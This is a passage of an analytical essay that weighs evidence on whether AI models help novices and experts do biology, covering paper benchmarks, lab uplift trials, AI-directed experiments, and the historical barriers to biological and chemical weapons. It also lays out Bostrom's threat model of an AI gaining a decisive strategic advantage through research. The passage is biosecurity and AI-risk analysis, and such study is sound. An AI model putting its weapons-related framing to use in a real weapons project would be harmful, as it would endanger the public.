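|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 27.7% | 22.2% | 43.8% (o3) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 31.0% | 41.1% (average) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 32.5% | 49.2% |

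Without models, the novices scored 5.1% on the VCT and 10.4% on the HPCT. With models, they outscored the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline, but not on the MBCT.

All-or-nothing scoring exaggerates these gaps. If each VCT question contains seven independent statements, as assumed earlier, the novices would have judged about 65% of statements correctly without models and 83% with them, compared with 81% for the virologists. With models, the novices went from not much better than chance to about the virologists' level. Their two-point lead is based on ten novices, who could spend much longer on each question than the virologists could, so it is safer to say that they matched the virologists than that they beat them.

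The assisted novices also scored 28% on the VCT when they could have scored around 44% by submitting o3's answer to each question. Zhang and colleagues found that 83% of the assisted participants tried to verify the models' answers, and that those who deferred to the models more tended to do better. A beginner who can't tell a good answer from a bad one may reject a correct answer after checking it, and on a multiple-response question, wrongly changing the answer for one statement is enough to lose the point.

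On Humanity's Last Exam the order was reversed, with assisted novices scoring 27.8% and the best model alone 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a model especially helps on open-ended questions. A simpler explanation is that the novices could browse the web while the models answered from a single prompt, and a few participants came across the exam's questions posted in full online.

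The models made no clear difference on one of the eight sets, a long virology task on which novices scored 58.2% without models and 53.4% with them. The researchers gave every participant the published paper the task was based on. They think this left the models little to add, because participants had to read one document rather than search for information. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the scores on this task are less reliable than the others.

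*Novice Uplift?*, a blog post drafted with the help of several chatbots, objects that a multiplier of 4.16 is less impressive than it sounds, since it means going from 5% to 17%. The post also criticises the small and uneven sample. The first objection isn't very strong, because the low scores mostly reflect the difficulty of the tests, on which virologists themselves get 22%. The second is stronger, because ten people produced all the results on the question sets. Some of the study's participants also had experience testing language models, so they may have been better at using them than most beginners.

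Participants were also overconfident. When they said they were 100% confident in an answer, those with models were right about 45% of the time and those without about 35%. In a laboratory, a confident mistake can waste a week of work.

### Written protocols and developers' trials

In a test closer to laboratory work, AISI asked people without a scientific background to write protocols for a virology procedure. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those who used frontier models as for those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). AISI grades protocols written by models on a ten-point scale, where a score below five means at least one essential part is missing. It has tested some of those protocols in a laboratory to check that the scale is sensible.

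This agrees well with the 4.16 that Zhang and colleagues found, but AISI doesn't say how many people took part or how often the internet group succeeded. The missing success rate matters a lot. If 2% of the internet group wrote a feasible protocol, odds 4.7 times higher would mean about 9% with a model, so nearly everyone would still fail. If half of the internet group succeeded, the same increase in odds would mean about 82% with a model, and writing a feasible protocol would be routine.

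AI developers also run trials before releasing some models. Anthropic tested novices on planning tasks related to biological weapons before it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4. According to Zhang and colleagues, the company found notable uplift, which contributed to its decision to put Opus 4 under stricter safety measures. They add that earlier uplift studies had as few as 8 to 10 participants and usually tested one model. With five people in each group, one participant's result changes the group's success rate by 20 percentage points, so a trial that small can detect only very large effects.

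OpenAI ran a bigger trial with GPT-4 in early 2024, using 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. Access to the model raised the accuracy of the experts' written answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25 points, but neither gain was statistically significant. More recently, Anthropic reported a trial with its 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview in which PhD biologists earned about 64% of the available marks with a model and 37% with the internet alone. Even their best plans were not fully workable. These participants were experts, so the result is only weak evidence of how much a 2026 model would help a beginner, but it suggests that the benefit on written tasks has persisted as models have improved.

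### The trial with 153 novices

Active Site, a nonprofit, ran the large laboratory trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. Its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, compares the problem to driving, since someone who has memorised the driver's manual may still drive badly.

Hong and colleagues enrolled 153 people, mostly undergraduates. About half studied a biological subject, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and frontier models, and 76 to use the internet alone. The two groups worked in separate rooms for 39 four-hour sessions, 156 hours in total.

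The five tasks were handling tiny volumes of liquid accurately, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus that can't multiply on its own, and measuring RNA. Growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus were the core tasks, which together model how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main outcome, which the researchers registered publicly before the work began, was the share of people who completed all three.

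For each task, participants received a goal but had to find their own protocol and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as many times as they liked. Everyone could watch YouTube and read online forums but could not post questions or ask another person for help.

The model group could use everything that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic then offered, without the usual safety filters, so refusals should not have held them back much. GPT-5 came out on 7 August, two weeks before the trial ended, and the researchers added it at once. All 153 participants had four hours of training in using language models before they were randomly assigned to groups.

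The staff who measured the results didn't know which group a sample came from, so any expectation that the models would help couldn't bias how they judged borderline samples. The researchers counted the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions as having failed, so a group couldn't improve its score by losing its weakest members.

The table gives the percentage of each group that succeeded. The odds ratios are calculated from these results, and a ratio above 1 means the model group did better.

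| Task | With models (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes | 82% | 78% | 1.3 |
| Growing cells (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.8 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.8 |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.7 |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.6 |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.8 |

Four people with models and five without them completed the core tasks. The model group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest (P = 0.059), meaning that a gap at least that large in the models' favour would occur about 6% of the time if the models made no difference.

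If the comparison includes only the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap in growing cells widens to 79.7% against 62.5% and becomes statistically significant. This result deserves some caution because the people who stayed in each group may differ, even though random assignment made the groups alike at the start. Growing cells was also one of several tasks tested, so a significant result on one of them might have occurred by chance.

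The models also seem to have saved time. People with models succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average, and in fewer attempts. The researchers split the later four tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of them, a larger share of the model group than of the group without models had reached that step. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate tests would be, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already completed the first four, so a group that starts well will tend to be ahead at every later step. A statistical analysis that allowed for the order of the steps put the probability that models helped people progress at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

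### Too few successes to settle the question

The trial's main result is that so few people succeeded that it couldn't have detected a moderate benefit.

Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core tasks, so they planned for about 75 people per group, which would have given the trial 90% power. But only about 6% of participants succeeded, and power depends heavily on the number of successes. If models had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If they had tripled the odds, the chance would have been about three quarters.

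The evidence that having a model was a disadvantage is equally weak. Nobody could attempt the virus task until they had grown cells successfully, so anyone who produced the virus and assembled the DNA had completed the core sequence. About 14 people in the model group produced the virus, and four of them also assembled the DNA. In the internet group, five of the nine who produced the virus did. If two more of the 14 had assembled the DNA, the model group would have come out ahead.

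The researchers also pooled all five tasks in one analysis. They estimated that on a typical task of this kind, a novice with a model is 1.42 times as likely to succeed, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The model might therefore moderately reduce a novice's chance of success or more than double it, but they put the probability of some benefit at about 86%. They chose this method after seeing the low success rates, so it provides weaker evidence than the analysis they had registered in advance. A benefit of about 1.4 times is still a reasonable best guess, and one above 2.6 times is unlikely.

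The results surprised forecasters. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people for forecasts. They were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The table shows their median forecasts for completing the core tasks.

| Forecasters | Internet only | With models |
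|---|---|---|
| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecast for the model group was clearly too high. A 27% success rate would have meant about 21 successes among 77 people, but there were four. The 12% forecast for the internet group would have meant nine successes instead of five, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

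The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, though there were only 17 virologists and the differences between the groups of forecasters weren't statistically significant. They mostly erred by overestimating novices. They thought nearly a third would manage the core tasks with only the internet, perhaps because people who have done a procedure for years forget how much they had to learn. They may have been about right about how much a model helps. Their two median forecasts imply that a model would raise success by about a third, which is almost exactly what the pooled analysis estimated for the core tasks (1.32 times).

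### Why the models didn't help more

DNA assembly was the only task on which the model group did worse than the internet group, and the one on which the models gave the most bad advice. The models had to analyse sequences and recommend specific fragments and materials, and they often got these wrong. People with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but they were no more likely to ask for the right ones. AISI's tests in 2025 found a similar weakness. Models could retrieve the DNA sequences a design needed but struggled to put them in the correct order.

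The models were much better suited to helping participants grow cells, because participants could ask for step-by-step instructions and follow them. The task was also easier than the researchers had expected, which is partly why the trial could detect a likely benefit. The tasks that almost everybody failed provided much less data.

Some participants may have used the models badly. Forty percent of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of the cells or of an unfamiliar machine could have shown the model details a beginner wouldn't know to mention. The amount of text participants exchanged with the models over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens.

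Neither the amount of model use nor the number of images predicted who would succeed at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check. The odds ratio for heavier use was 1.39, but the confidence interval, from 0.71 to 2.73, was too wide to tell whether it helped. People who struggle may ask more questions, which would hide a real benefit. These results also don't rule out a benefit from better prompting, as opposed to more of it.

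Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how fast to move a hand. Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, people who had models came to think they were less useful, while people who didn't have them became more convinced that not having them was a disadvantage. The two groups reported similar effort and frustration, so the people with models probably lost confidence in them because of their experience using them, not because the work was unpleasant.

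Hong and colleagues suggest that novices also have trouble catching a model's mistakes and asking good follow-up questions. This could explain why trained researchers report benefiting more from AI than the novices did, though the trial included no experts for comparison.

### Smaller laboratory studies

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study with ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never worked in a wet lab. The three-day task was to get *E. coli* to take up a piece of DNA and make a harmless protein related to insulin. Five participants had the internet and OpenAI's o1, and the other five had only the internet.

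Three of the five people with o1 finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, four people with o1 and three without it had finished. A chemical test then failed to find the protein in one person's sample from each group, which left three confirmed successes with o1 and two without.

The first-attempt result favoured o1, but a difference at least that large would happen by chance about 26% of the time. Staff also briefly helped people who got stuck, which may have narrowed the gap by making up for the lack of a model. The researchers concluded that the task was too easy to separate the groups well.

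The study is more useful for its observations of how people worked. Participants complained that o1's answers were so detailed that reading them slowed the experiment down. The earlier version with voice and video, which had told people to press a red button that didn't exist, also distracted them. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that studies like theirs should give up on statistical significance and concentrate on how people and models interact. Close observation is a good way to learn why people fail, and ten participants are enough to reveal a misleading instruction. But it can't measure how much a model raises the success rate, which is what policymakers usually ask about.

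AISI is more optimistic. It says that in its internal studies novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they had a model, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It doesn't report the number of participants or the success rate for people without a model, so we can't tell how much the model helped, if at all. The link between use and success doesn't show that the model caused the success, because a motivated participant will probably both ask more questions and take more care, and someone whose experiment is going well has more steps left to ask about.

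AISI's finding may still be right, although it differs from what Hong and colleagues saw among people growing cells. The tasks, models or participants may have differed, but AISI hasn't published enough detail to tell.

### How the paper and laboratory results fit together

Laboratory work takes physical skill, which a model can't supply, but that can't fully explain the gap.

Suppose a task requires good instructions and steady hands, and one novice in five has steady enough hands. If a model raises the share of novices with good instructions from 20% to 70%, and the two requirements are unrelated, success rises from 4% to 14%. The lack of manual skill keeps both rates low, but the model still makes success 3.5 times as likely, the same improvement that Zhang and colleagues found on paper. The pooled estimate from the laboratory is only 1.4 times, and the upper end of its interval is 2.6,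 so something besides unsteady hands must have reduced the benefit.

One likely reason is that the internet group could also find good instructions. The laboratory tasks were standard techniques, with plenty of videos and guides available. Participants had 156 hours and could search again when an experiment failed. The VCT's writers, by contrast, tried to write questions that a web search couldn't answer, so a model can add much more. The long virology task in the study by Zhang and colleagues fits this explanation, since the models' advantage disappeared once everyone had the right paper.

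The six days that the model group saved on growing cells also suggest that a model may mostly speed up people's search for instructions that they would have found anyway. An eight-week trial that measures who finishes misses much of this benefit, which would matter to someone with less time.

Novices with good manual skills may also be the ones who find good instructions without help. If success on the DNA task had been unrelated to success on the virus task, about 2% of the internet group and 3% of the model group would have passed both. The actual shares were two to three times as high in the internet group and nearly twice as high in the model group, which suggests that a few capable people did well at everything. In that case, a model mainly improves the instructions of people who then fail for another reason, so its help hardly affects the results.

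A novice can earn a point on a written question by copying the model's answer, but at the bench the novice has to understand the answer well enough to use it. Even on paper, novices with a model's help scored well below the best model on most tests. They probably make even less use of a model's ability when the problem is a dish of unhealthy cells and nobody has written a question about it.

The laboratory result might therefore differ for a task with no good videos, or for people who already have steady hands. It also might not carry over to someone working alone outside a trial. The researchers supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials and simplified some of the tasks, so participants avoided several obstacles that a beginner would normally face.

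### Repeating the trial with newer models

In a post for METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, writes that developers launched four new frontier models while it was running. Setting up the trial took four people more than a year. It cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million he gives for LAB-Bench but far more than his estimate of $0.4 million for the VCT. Most of the cost is fixed, so testing an additional model would add little. He proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check whether the cheaper benchmarks are still informative.

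Righetti also warns that a trial may understate what a model can do, because the result partly depends on how well the participants use it. People may need months to learn to use a new model or to build better tools around it. This concern has grown since 2025, because the models have improved on the laboratory tests and more people use them every day. Neither change guarantees a larger benefit in the laboratory, but the 2025 estimate was based on older models and less practised users.

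Parry and colleagues report that, after learning the results, the forecasters expected slow progress. The forecasters' median forecast was that 7% of the model group would complete the core tasks in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. These forecasts may be too low. They came from people who had just been far too optimistic and may have overcorrected, and forecasters have often underestimated how quickly models improve on benchmarks.

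A repeat with the same number of people would very probably detect a gain of 15 percentage points, which Righetti gives as an example of a larger effect, but it would be nearly useless for checking the forecast. To have an 80% chance of telling an 11% success rate from 6.6%, researchers would need about 500 people in each group. Fewer would be enough if they measured how far each person got instead of counting only those who finished. The 2025 trial found its clearest signs of a benefit in this measure, although someone who completes most of the steps still doesn't have the final product.

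## Does expert-level question answering speed up research and technology?

Trained scientists should get more out of a model than novices do, because they can spot bad advice and have the skill and equipment to follow good advice. In two projects from 2025 and 2026, a model proposed experiments that scientists or robots carried out. In a third, a model picked out a puzzling stretch of DNA for scientists to study. All three produced interesting results, but the companies involved measured the gains themselves, and people contributed more than the headlines suggest. The projects show models speeding up parts of research, though the argument that AI could give someone overwhelming technological power depends on much more than that.

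### A cloning method and a protein recipe

OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes a project with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up. The project aimed to improve molecular cloning, the routine job of joining pieces of DNA and getting bacteria to take them up and copy them. In each of five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5 proposed eight to ten variants of a standard joining method. Scientists tested them and counted the colonies, and the best results went into the next prompt. The model also proposed 13 ways of getting the DNA into the bacteria. The scientists answered its clarifying questions but gave it no ideas of their own.

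By the end, the same amount of DNA produced 79 times as many correct clones. The model's most original idea, adding two proteins that help matching ends of DNA pair up, raised output 2.6-fold. A much simpler change, packing the bacteria more densely before adding the DNA, raised it 36-fold.

The scientists first tested each of the 44 variants only once, and the best results from single measurements tend to be inflated by chance. When they retested the top eight, many showed smaller effects. The 79-fold figure is more trustworthy because it comes from three independent experiments.

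The 79-fold improvement doesn't make research 79 times faster. A scientist who needs one correct clone can find it among a handful of colonies and gains little from thousands. The improvement matters mainly to people who build very large collections of DNA variants. OpenAI doesn't expect the new joining method to compete with the simpler standard one for most purposes.

The second project used robots for most of the scientists' manual work. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company in Boston. They wanted to make a test protein more cheaply in a mixture that contains extract from broken-open bacteria but no living cells. Over six rounds in six months, the laboratory tested almost 30,000 recipes designed by the model. The best one made the protein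 for $422 a gram, 40% less than the best published recipe, which cost $698 a gram.

The saving has two sources, which can be separated with the paper's own numbers.

| | Published record | Best GPT-5 recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Protein per litre | 2.4 g | 3.0 g |
| Cost per litre | $1,676 | about $1,280 |
| of which cell extract and DNA | about $1,530 | about $1,200 |
| of which all other ingredients | about $145 | about $80 |
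| Cost per gram | $698 | $422 |

Roughly half of the improvement came from a higher yield and half from a cheaper mixture. About five-sixths of the saving on the mixture came from using less cell extract and DNA. The laboratory used the same amounts of both in every standard reaction, so the model doesn't seem to have chosen them. It still deserves some credit for that saving, because it chose the other ingredients, and using less extract and DNA is only worthwhile if the yield holds up.

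Ginkgo's staff also wrote all the instructions for the robots, prepared and loaded the materials, and bought ingredients that the model suggested. Before the fourth round, they improved the DNA and the extract, and the team gave the model internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper describing the published record. Performance then jumped, but so much had changed at once that it is impossible to say how much each change contributed. GPT-5 had suggested several of the record recipe's key ingredients before it saw that paper, which is better evidence of useful expertise than the jump.

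The 40% comes from comparing Ginkgo's measurements with a figure from another laboratory, so differences between the laboratories could account for some of it. The recipes may also be specific to the test protein. When the team used one recipe to make twelve other proteins, only six came out in amounts large enough to see with a standard method.

Neither project had a comparison group. A team of biologists given the same number of attempts might have found the denser bacteria, and ordinary optimisation software might have made substantial progress with 30,000 recipes. The projects show that a model can direct useful laboratory work, but not how much better or faster it is than the alternatives.

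### Anthropic's enzyme claim

The third case is Anthropic's claim, in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026), that its model Claude found an unknown enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Scientists first noticed CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, as an odd repeating pattern in bacterial DNA, and later turned it into a tool for editing genes.

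Anthropic's scientists asked Claude to search a huge database for interesting reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA*, about 950 copies of Claude worked in parallel for 21 hours. They identified more than 200,000 of these enzymes, chose 3,500 to examine more closely and narrowed those to 20. One copy found a long row of regularly spaced repeats beside a reverse transcriptase gene in viruses that infect bacteria.

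Human scientists did all the laboratory work. Their first experiments indicate that cells copy the repeats into short pieces of RNA, so the repeats may have a function, but nobody knows yet what it is. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that the results appear in a preprint that other scientists haven't reviewed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the UN Security Council that the system "may constitute a new gene editing mechanism". In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Aaron Engelhart, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, said the results were interesting but "don't demonstrate gene editing".

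Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had just finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said his unpublished research described the same system and called it "essentially the same finding". He also said his team had been sharing its research with Claude, The Irish Times reports in *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

The dispute raises the questions of whether the finding was new and whether the model worked it out unaided. If Mestre is right, the finding was new only to the published literature. Typing results into a chatbot doesn't automatically put them into the model that a company later uses for a search. But if those conversations had been used in training, the model might have partly recalled the result, and outsiders can't easily check whether they were.

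For the speed of research, the second question matters more. If the agents found the pattern independently, they took 21 hours to find something that Mestre had described in his own unpublished research, and coming second would hardly matter. Comparing those 21 hours with a whole research project would still overstate the model's speed advantage, because the project presumably covered much more than spotting a pattern in a database. If the group's results had leaked into the model, the episode would be weak evidence of how fast a model can discover things.

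### Plasmids and other unfinished work

In both OpenAI projects, the model worked on a narrow problem, and each attempt produced a number it could try to improve. Models have done worse when they had to deliver a complete product. AISI tested this with plasmids, small circles of DNA that biologists use, for example, to carry genes into cells. Designing one on a computer requires working out which pieces of DNA it needs, finding their sequences, joining them in the right order and saving the result in the right format.

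By late 2025, models with search tools could find the DNA sequences for a plasmid in online databases even when the instructions didn't name them. But they struggled to complete the whole design, for instance because they joined the sequences in the wrong order. A model that finds every sequence would do well on separate questions about them, but a plasmid with its sequences in the wrong order may not work at all.

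AISI nevertheless thinks that models might shorten plasmid design from weeks to days, mostly by doing the searching. This is compatible with the models' failures if a trained biologist is in charge, because she can see that two pieces are the wrong way round and swap them. A novice can't, so the same design can set her back a week. In the large laboratory trial, the models' bad advice about DNA assembly went largely uncaught.

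AISI's result covers models up to October 2025 and may be out of date. Later evidence on the same skill is indirect. In OpenAI's private LabWorkBench test, models must predict or explain how changes to real laboratory protocols affect the outcome. GPT-Rosalind, an OpenAI model for the life sciences, scored 63.2%, against 55.8% for the general-purpose GPT-5.5. The 2026 enzyme search also involved handling DNA sequences on a far larger scale than AISI's test did. Neither task ends in a finished plasmid, so only repeating AISI's test would show whether the weakness remains.

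### Bostrom's argument from research to dominance

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known case that superior research ability could bring extreme power. He lists technology research among a handful of abilities that would matter most strategically if an AI were far better at them than everyone else. Such a system could invent weapons, surveillance tools or manufacturing methods that nobody could match, giving itself or its owner a decisive strategic advantage.

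Bostrom was writing about superintelligence, meaning a system far beyond the best human minds in almost every field. People now make a similar argument about models that merely match experts, on the grounds that there can be so many of them. That version needs four premises:

1. A shortage of expertise is what holds research back.
2. Many copies of a model can do the work of scarce experts.
3. Somebody can build what the research produces.
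4. Rivals take so long to catch up that the leader can make its lead permanent.

### How much faster expertise can make research

Smith and colleagues name two bottlenecks in science, hands-on laboratory work and intelligence. If both matter, removing one has a limited effect. Suppose a project takes ten months, four for reading, planning and analysis and six for experiments and waiting for results. A model that did all the thinking instantly would cut the project to six months, a speed-up of about 1.7 times, and could shorten it further only by changing the experiments.

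Defenders of the argument reply that a model with good judgement about what to try would reduce the number of wasted experiments. If it also halved the bench work, the project would take three months, which is 3.3 times faster. A laboratory can also run many experiments side by side. Ginkgo's standard reaction took about 20 hours, so six rounds could in principle have fitted into less than a week. The six months went on other work, such as running hundreds of plates on shared equipment and improving the materials. More robots or better planning could shorten some of that work. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) argues that the bottleneck in much of the life sciences is repeated trial and error, which automated laboratories are meant to speed up.

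The reply about running experiments in parallel is fairly convincing for quick, cheap experiments in small volumes, but much less so for growing a crop or for a drug trial that has to follow patients for two years. The reply about wasted experiments has less support so far. In the Ginkgo project, a second model, prompted to act as a senior scientist, scored GPT-5's designs before the robots ran them. The best recipes came from both high- and low-scoring designs, and costs kept falling in the two rounds without scoring. Models have also been poor at predicting the results of recent experiments. Today's models seem better at suggesting reasonable things to try than at predicting which will work.

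### What many copies can do

The enzyme search is a good example of copies of a model replacing scarce specialists, since few laboratories could hire hundreds of specialists for a day. Anthropic says an experienced scientist would need weeks to months for the same analysis. If it would take three months, the 950 copies finished in about a hundredth of the time.

That search was easy to divide because each copy could examine different enzymes independently. Copies help much less with a single difficult judgement, since they tend to make the same mistakes. If *n* equally good advisers have errors with a pairwise correlation of *ρ*, averaging their opinions is as good as averaging *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. A thousand copies are therefore equivalent to about two independent advisers if the correlation is 0.5, and about ten if it is 0.1. Human experts share mistakes too, but probably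 fewer, because they come from different laboratories and have seen different things go wrong.

The premise therefore holds for searching, screening and routine analysis, but mostly fails for deciding which big idea to pursue. Giving copies of a model different instructions, tools or sources, or mixing models from several companies, would probably help. But the agents that predicted laboratory results in an earlier test included different set-ups, and they still agreed with one another more than with the measurements.

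Expertise may also soon stop being the main expense of research. Smith and colleagues report that in automated laboratories, most of the cost of experiments comes from materials rather than staff. Extra copies of a model then produce more ideas, but testing them still costs money.

### From a design to something that works

GPT-5 suggested several enzymes that might have improved the Ginkgo recipe, but the team left most of them out because it couldn't buy them. In the cloning project, ideas that needed special ingredients had to wait for a later round. These were small delays in well-supplied laboratories doing common kinds of work. An unusual technology needs parts that no supplier stocks, and someone has to make those parts first, often with machines that don't exist yet.

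Robots can do some of the laboratory work. OpenAI and its partners had a robot repeat part of the cloning experiment with a standard method and an improved one. The robot's results showed a 2.1-fold improvement, close to the 2.4-fold that people got, and would have led a scientist to the same conclusion. But the robot grew only about a tenth as many colonies as people did, so it is good enough for comparing two methods but not yet for work in which the quantity matters.

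The best reply is that whoever has a strong model can pay to use other people's machines and factories. Ginkgo sells laboratory work as a service, and its own team paid another company to make DNA in bulk. Better models could also help to design better robots, and Amodei has not ruled out Claude operating laboratory equipment in future. This reply seems right for an actor with plenty of money. The argument then predicts that, if materials, machines and factories limit what a model's owner can build, cheap expertise mostly increases the power of governments and companies that already have those things.

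### How long a lead would last

Bostrom recognised that his argument depends on timing. He thought the gap between the leading project and the next would probably be a few months to a few years, as it had been for many past technologies. That gap is decisive if the leader's AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in days or weeks, but probably not if the change takes many years.

Suppose a country has a model six months before its rivals, which is about the lag AISI reported in late 2025 between proprietary and openly available models. If the model makes the country's research 1.7 times faster, as in the ten-month project above, the country does about ten months of ordinary research in those six months. Its rivals do six, so it ends up four months ahead. Once the rivals have the same model, they can do those four months of research in less than two and a half months.

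If the model instead makes research ten times faster, the leader does 60 months of work in six months and ends up four and a half years ahead. Once its rivals had the model, they would still reach that position in under six months if they could buy the same laboratories and materials and nobody stopped them. But four and a half years is a large military lead, and a leader willing to use it might well stop them. So the length of the head start matters less than how much the model speeds up research, which depends on the first three premises.

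A leader could also use its model to build the next one faster and so extend its lead. This is Bostrom's main reason for thinking that one project might get far ahead of all the others. A gap of a few months in 2025 doesn't refute it, because the gap could widen once AI does most of the work of improving AI.

The enzyme dispute suggests that knowledge gained with a model can be hard to keep exclusive even for a few months. In addition to the Copenhagen group's claim, there was a team at Stanford University that, according to Amodei, had independently described a comparable but distinct system. Three groups were working on closely related biology at about the same time, and at least two had access to Claude. A developer that kept its best model to itself would have a longer lead than one that sold access, but it would lose sales that help pay for the next model.

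## What does it change about who could build biological or chemical weapons?

Models have probably made it easier for someone with scientific training to work out what to do at each stage of a weapons project. It is much less clear that they have increased the number of people who could finish one. OpenAI and Anthropic treat their newest models as able to help novices with known biological weapons, largely because they can't rule that out. The best laboratory evidence, from 2025, suggests that models help beginners only a little, if at all.

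### Why having the design wasn't enough

In June 1945, a month before the United States tested its first atomic bomb, the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch of the design with measurements and a detailed description. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and Stalin gave their work top priority, yet copying the bomb took them four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. In a 1995 newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie and his colleague Graham Spinardi explain that Fuchs could pass on only explicit knowledge, so Soviet engineers had to develop the practical skills themselves. Some of the delay came from having to produce plutonium in a country wrecked by war, so the need to develop those skills doesn't account for all four years.

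MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, concluded that the world could partly forget how to make nuclear weapons. If the designers died without training successors, anyone who wanted the weapons again would have to repeat something like the original invention. But in a newspaper article they accepted that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly.

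Knowledge is only part of what a nuclear programme needs. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* also lists nuclear material, scientists, processing plants, money, a test site and institutions that can manage a huge construction project. A language model could do some of the scientists' work, but it can't supply nuclear material.

Biological weapons look easy to make because ordinary laboratories already use much of the same equipment. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons at George Mason University, thinks this has misled governments for decades. On the podcast Hear This Idea, in the episode *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she says analysts borrowed their reasoning from nuclear weapons, where materials are the main obstacle, and concluded that biological weapons must be easy to make because their materials are easy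 to get.

She and a colleague interviewed people who had worked in the American and Soviet programmes, and came to think that the main obstacle was expertise that civilian scientists lack. In the 1970s the Soviet Union staffed one new institute with leading virologists, who needed about five years to learn the work even with experienced weapons scientists training them. American veterans told her it took them about two decades to feel they knew enough. By her count, only those two countries succeeded, and even their success was limited.

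Experts often underestimate how hard it is to make a biological weapon. An interviewer asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could do it, and he said that of course they could. She then had him go through the project stage by stage. At each stage he thought of something else the terrorists would need to know, and by the end he had changed his mind. American weapons veterans changed their minds in the same way.

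Kathleen Vogel, another scholar of biological weapons, found a similar problem in open research. Ouagrham-Gormley describes Vogel's study of a virology experiment that depended on one routine preparation step, which students learn in class. A visiting researcher spent about a year learning the step in the laboratory that had mastered it. He succeeded there but couldn't repeat it in his home laboratory, perhaps because local conditions differed in some way that nobody had measured.

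Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, argues that a programme's success can depend on how it organises and manages its staff, as well as on their individual skill. Secret programmes have trouble passing on laboratory skills, because people learn them by working side by side and secrecy requires keeping people apart. She found the same constraints in South Africa's programme and in Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult.

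Aum had money and members with scientific training, but its attempts at biological weapons failed. It did make a nerve agent, which it released on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people. So a group that can't make a biological weapon may still be able to kill people with a chemical one. Ouagrham-Gormley thinks living organisms are especially hard to work with because they are unpredictable and each kind requires its own expertise. A group that fails with one organism and switches to another has to start again.

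These cases are good evidence that weapons projects are hard even for well-funded organisations, but weaker evidence about what a model changes, since nobody in them had one. A model might help most with the isolation that secrecy creates. Someone in a secret project can't ask a colleague down the corridor why an experiment failed, and models have become good at answering that kind of question. But a model can't watch someone's technique at the bench or make a badly run group work well together.

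### The argument that the barrier is weak

The best-known challenge to the older view is *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), by Brent and McKelvey of RAND, an American policy research organisation. They argue that safety tests give false comfort because the tests assume that an attacker needs tacit knowledge.

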